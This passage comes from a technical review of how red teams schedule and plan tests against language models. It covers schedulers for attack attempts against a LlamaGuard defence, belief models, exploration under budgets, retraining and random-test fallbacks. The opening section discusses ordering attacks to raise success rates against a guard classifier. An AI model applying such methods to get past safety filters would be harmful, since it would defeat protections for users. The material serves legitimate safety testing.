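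Much of that fall reflects LlamaGuard's protection, since even the best scheduler reached only 34.6 per cent. The gap between 19 and 34.6 per cent better measures the damage from the stale order. Smaller gaps in the table are hard to interpret because changing the order of the requests moved the five-attempt result for Thompson sampling by two to eight percentage points, depending on the setting. The same change moved the result for ranking with feedback by at most two points.

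Past success rates are still valuable when they apply. With no defence in place, removing these rates reduced the first method to a random order, and its success rate within five attempts fell from 77 to 19 per cent. Without them, language-model ranking reached 55 per cent and Thompson sampling reached 64, so feedback could replace most of the missing information.

Thompson sampling could correct the old rates quickly because it gave them little weight. A past rate of $p$ became the distribution Beta($5p+1$, $5(1-p)+1$), as if the tester had seen only five earlier results. An attack with a past rate of 80 per cent started at Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 0.71. After ten acceptable responses, the mean would fall to 0.29. A planner could discount old results in the same way when testing a new model or defence.

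None of the four schedulers looked ahead. Each fixed its order before starting on a request and used the results only for later requests. The study therefore shows how wrong a belief model can become after a change in defences, but not whether the error would worsen a planner's results more than a greedy policy's.

### When the right explanation is missing

A red team without useful past results could ask a language model to propose explanations for the target's behaviour, then choose tests that tell them apart. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, tried this approach in November on a different problem, working out what a hidden Python function does. Their system works as follows:

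1. A language model sees one example of an input and its output, and writes 64 candidate programs.
2. The system groups programs that behave alike and gives each group a probability, based on how likely the language model was to write those programs.
3. It chooses the input with the highest expected information gain and observes the hidden function's output.
4. It discards every program that would have given a different output, and asks for new candidates if too few remain.
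5. It stops when one group has more than half the probability.

Chan and Cotterell tested six fairly small language models on 1,114 functions, with a limit of 30 examples per function. Depending on the model, 34 to 63 per cent of runs settled on a wrong program, 13 to 49 per cent ended with no proposed program that fitted all the observed outputs, and 17 to 33 per cent ended with a correct program.

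The choice of query rule made much less difference. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate of the six models:

| How the system chose inputs | Correct programs | Average examples used |
|---|---|---|
| No queries, most probable group | 21.7% | – |
| Language model chose for itself | 25.0% | 11.1 |
| Expected information gain | 33.5% | 10.8 |
| Most different predicted outputs | 37.8% | 11.1 |
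| Least similar to earlier inputs | 31.6% | 11.1 |
| Random | 35.3% | 11.6 |

Asking questions clearly helped, but random questions did about as well as carefully chosen ones. For every language model, accuracy differed by at most six percentage points across the query rules in the last four rows. Choosing questions by information gain saved about one example per run compared with choosing at random. Questions can only help distinguish between candidate programs that have already been proposed. Increasing the number of candidates improved accuracy more than choosing questions carefully did, and in tests on three of the models, accuracy was still rising at 256 candidates.

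Even when the right explanation is on the list, the system can favor a wrong one. Suppose the language model gives a wrong program a probability of 0.3 and the right one 0.1. If both fit every observed output and the system has discarded all the others, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Outputs can eliminate programs, but they don't change the ratio between those that remain. Chan and Cotterell prove that their exact method returns a wrong group only when that group started with a higher probability than the right one and fits every answer.

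The language models were also overconfident. The group they rated most probable was correct much less often than its probability implied, so the system stopped too soon. Runs that returned a program used fewer than three of the 30 available examples on average. A red team testing the customer-service assistant could make the same mistake. After a few failures, "it invents refund rules" and "it invents any rule that involves a deadline" might both fit the evidence. If the belief model gives the first explanation a much higher probability, the team could stop testing before it asks about warranty deadlines.

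This experiment used a greedy rule, so it did not directly test lookahead. Its hidden functions also always gave the same output for the same input, unlike a target model. Still, the results suggest that a red team should improve its list of possible weaknesses before it puts much effort into choosing tests.

### Can a language model do the planning itself?

Language models already choose the tests in systems such as CART, where their beliefs about the target are implicit in the text they write. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models explore under a limited budget. In one task, the model looked for the highest point of a hidden curve with several low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In another, it explored a tree whose most promising early branches were dead ends. In the third, it set 15 true-or-false variables to satisfy as many hidden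 conditions as possible. The instructions gave the budget and told the model to find the best result within it.

JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the language models with simple programs a few lines long. For the hidden curve, the program spread 80 per cent of its queries across the whole range and used the rest near the best point it had found so far. The table shows scores after 48 queries, as a share of the best possible result.

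| Method | Hidden curve | Tree | True-or-false variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, four runs of 12 queries | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four runs of 12 queries | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with four summaries | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

In the main comparison, no language model beat the simple program on any task. The models often committed early to a mediocre solution and used the remaining queries to make small changes to it. They also benefited less from larger budgets than the simple programs did. These results come from January 2026, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so newer models may explore better. The tasks also contained deliberate traps, which may be rarer or less tempting in a real campaign.

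Splitting the budget into four separate runs usually helped, even though one long run could in theory include all the same queries. Each new run starts without the commitments made in earlier ones. If a run of 48 queries succeeds 30 per cent of the time and a run of 12 succeeds 15 per cent of the time, four short runs have a 48 per cent chance of at least one success. Replacing the full history with periodic summaries also helped Qwen2.5-7B. For the hidden curve, the summaries listed the parts of the range that the model had not explored. A red team could do the same for topics or tools.

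Another option is to calculate the probabilities outside the language model. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) compared this approach with beliefs that GPT-4o wrote in its own words. In the first task, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Each hint about its position is right 85 per cent of the time, and listening for another loses one point. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100.

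Opening a door after one hint loses 6.5 points on average. Two matching hints raise the probability of choosing correctly to 97 per cent and the average gain to 6.7 points, so listening again is worthwhile. When GPT-4o kept its beliefs as free text, it opened a door immediately in every game and chose correctly in 32 of 40. With calculated probabilities, it usually listened first and chose correctly in 38 of 40.

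This advantage may be smaller than it looks. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same system for another experiment, it succeeded in 21 of 25 games, or 84 per cent, which is close to the 80 per cent for free text. In a larger network-security simulation with 64 possible hidden states, the free-text version had the higher average score, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The calculated version more often made the same choice when different histories implied the same probabilities.

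The calculation also used the correct probabilities for each hint. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned but did not run a test with wrong starting beliefs. They state that their guarantees fail when the model of the task is wrong. Calculating probabilities outside the language model can prevent errors in updating beliefs, but it cannot correct a false assumption about the target.

### Retraining the policy during the campaign

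*Step-DAD* most directly tests a remedy for wrong starting beliefs. The method starts with a policy trained in advance by Deep Adaptive Design. Partway through the real experiment, it uses the results so far to update the probabilities, then trains the policy further on simulations of the remaining tests, so the policy no longer has to work for histories that did not happen.

The first results come from experiments in which the starting beliefs were correct. The table shows the information gained, in nats, as lower bounds.

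| Experiment | Greedy | Fixed trained policy | Policy retrained once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating one hidden source (10 measurements) | – | 7.04 | 7.76 |
| Preference for money now or later (20 questions) | 4.45 | 4.78 | 6.71 |
| Consumer preferences (10 questions) | 13.33 | 10.18 | 13.88 |

In the consumer experiment, the fixed policy did worse than greedy choice even with a correct belief model, because its training had settled on a poor strategy. Retraining raised it to about the greedy level. The best time to retrain was usually around the middle of the experiment or shortly after, when there were enough results to learn from and enough tests left to benefit. In the source-location experiment, retraining for only about a minute produced a clear gain.

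Hedman and colleagues then moved the hidden source away from where training had assumed it would be. As the mismatch grew, the fixed policy's information gain fell almost to zero, while the retrained policy kept gaining information. The comparison did not include a greedy policy, so it does not show whether planning with retraining beats greedy choice when the starting beliefs are wrong.

Retraining can also help when the budget changes. Hedman and colleagues ran a 40-question experiment with a policy trained for 20. In one version, the fixed policy gained 1.0 nat of information after question 16, while a policy retrained after questions 8 and 16 gained at least 4.2.

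The method only updates the probabilities of explanations already in the belief model. An explanation with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the results, so retraining would not fix a policy like AR-BED's mammals-only version if its belief model contained only mammals. Hedman and colleagues say their method does not directly solve the problem of a wrong model, although it usually makes the policy more robust.

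### Replanning after each result

ENS already replans after every result, which limits the damage from mistakes that the results can reveal. For example, if B's first neighbour produces an acceptable response, the belief model can lower its prediction for the second neighbour before ENS chooses again.

The evidence that frequent replanning protects against wrong beliefs is indirect. In the source-location experiment, Hedman and colleagues found that more frequent retraining increased the information gained, up to a plateau, but the belief model in that test was correct. Replanning also does not help when the belief model updates incorrectly after each result, as in the example with 1,000 families.

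### Reserving some tests for random inputs

Random tests can reach failures that the belief model has ruled out. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) makes this argument for physical searches, citing the early search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which relied on a wrong model of where the aircraft might be. Searchers can't find an object outside the search area, however well they divide their effort, but any effort at its true location gives them some chance of finding it.

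Suppose a red team reserves 30 tests in a 300-test campaign and draws them at random from the whole pool. If a weakness that the planner ignores affects 5 per cent of the inputs, and each affected input always causes a failure, the random tests have a 79 per cent chance of finding it. If the weakness affects only 1 per cent of the inputs, the chance falls to 26 per cent. The team can also use these tests to check whether the belief model's predictions hold outside the areas the planner usually tests.

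No study covered here has tested whether random tests protect a planned red-teaming campaign against wrong beliefs. In the searches by Nguyen and colleagues, starting with ten random tests improved on pure greedy choice in only one of six cases. That experiment did not introduce a wrong belief model, so it is better evidence of how much random tests can set back a search than of how well they protect against wrong beliefs.

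### Falling back to greedy choice

A red team can also stop planning if the belief model fails the calibration checks described earlier. Suppose the belief model assigns a 0.8 chance of failure to each of 20 tests that resemble a recent failure, but only eight produce failures. If the tests are independent and the predictions are right, the probability of eight or fewer failures is about one in 10,000.

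In the example with 1,000 families, the probability of 332 clean results in a row is just under 5 per cent if the belief model is correct. A tester who switches to single questions at that point finds 6.7 failures on average with the remaining 668 tests, instead of almost none. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate assumes that the tester decides in advance to check once, after 332 tests. Checking after every test would cause more false alarms, unless the tester used a method designed for continuous checking, such as the betting approach of Hsu and Shekhar.

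Falling back on greedy choice makes sense only if tests with higher predicted chances of failure still fail more often than the others. If the ranking is wrong too, the team should use random tests while it rebuilds the belief model. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of switch in a red-teaming campaign, so the right threshold for switching is unknown.
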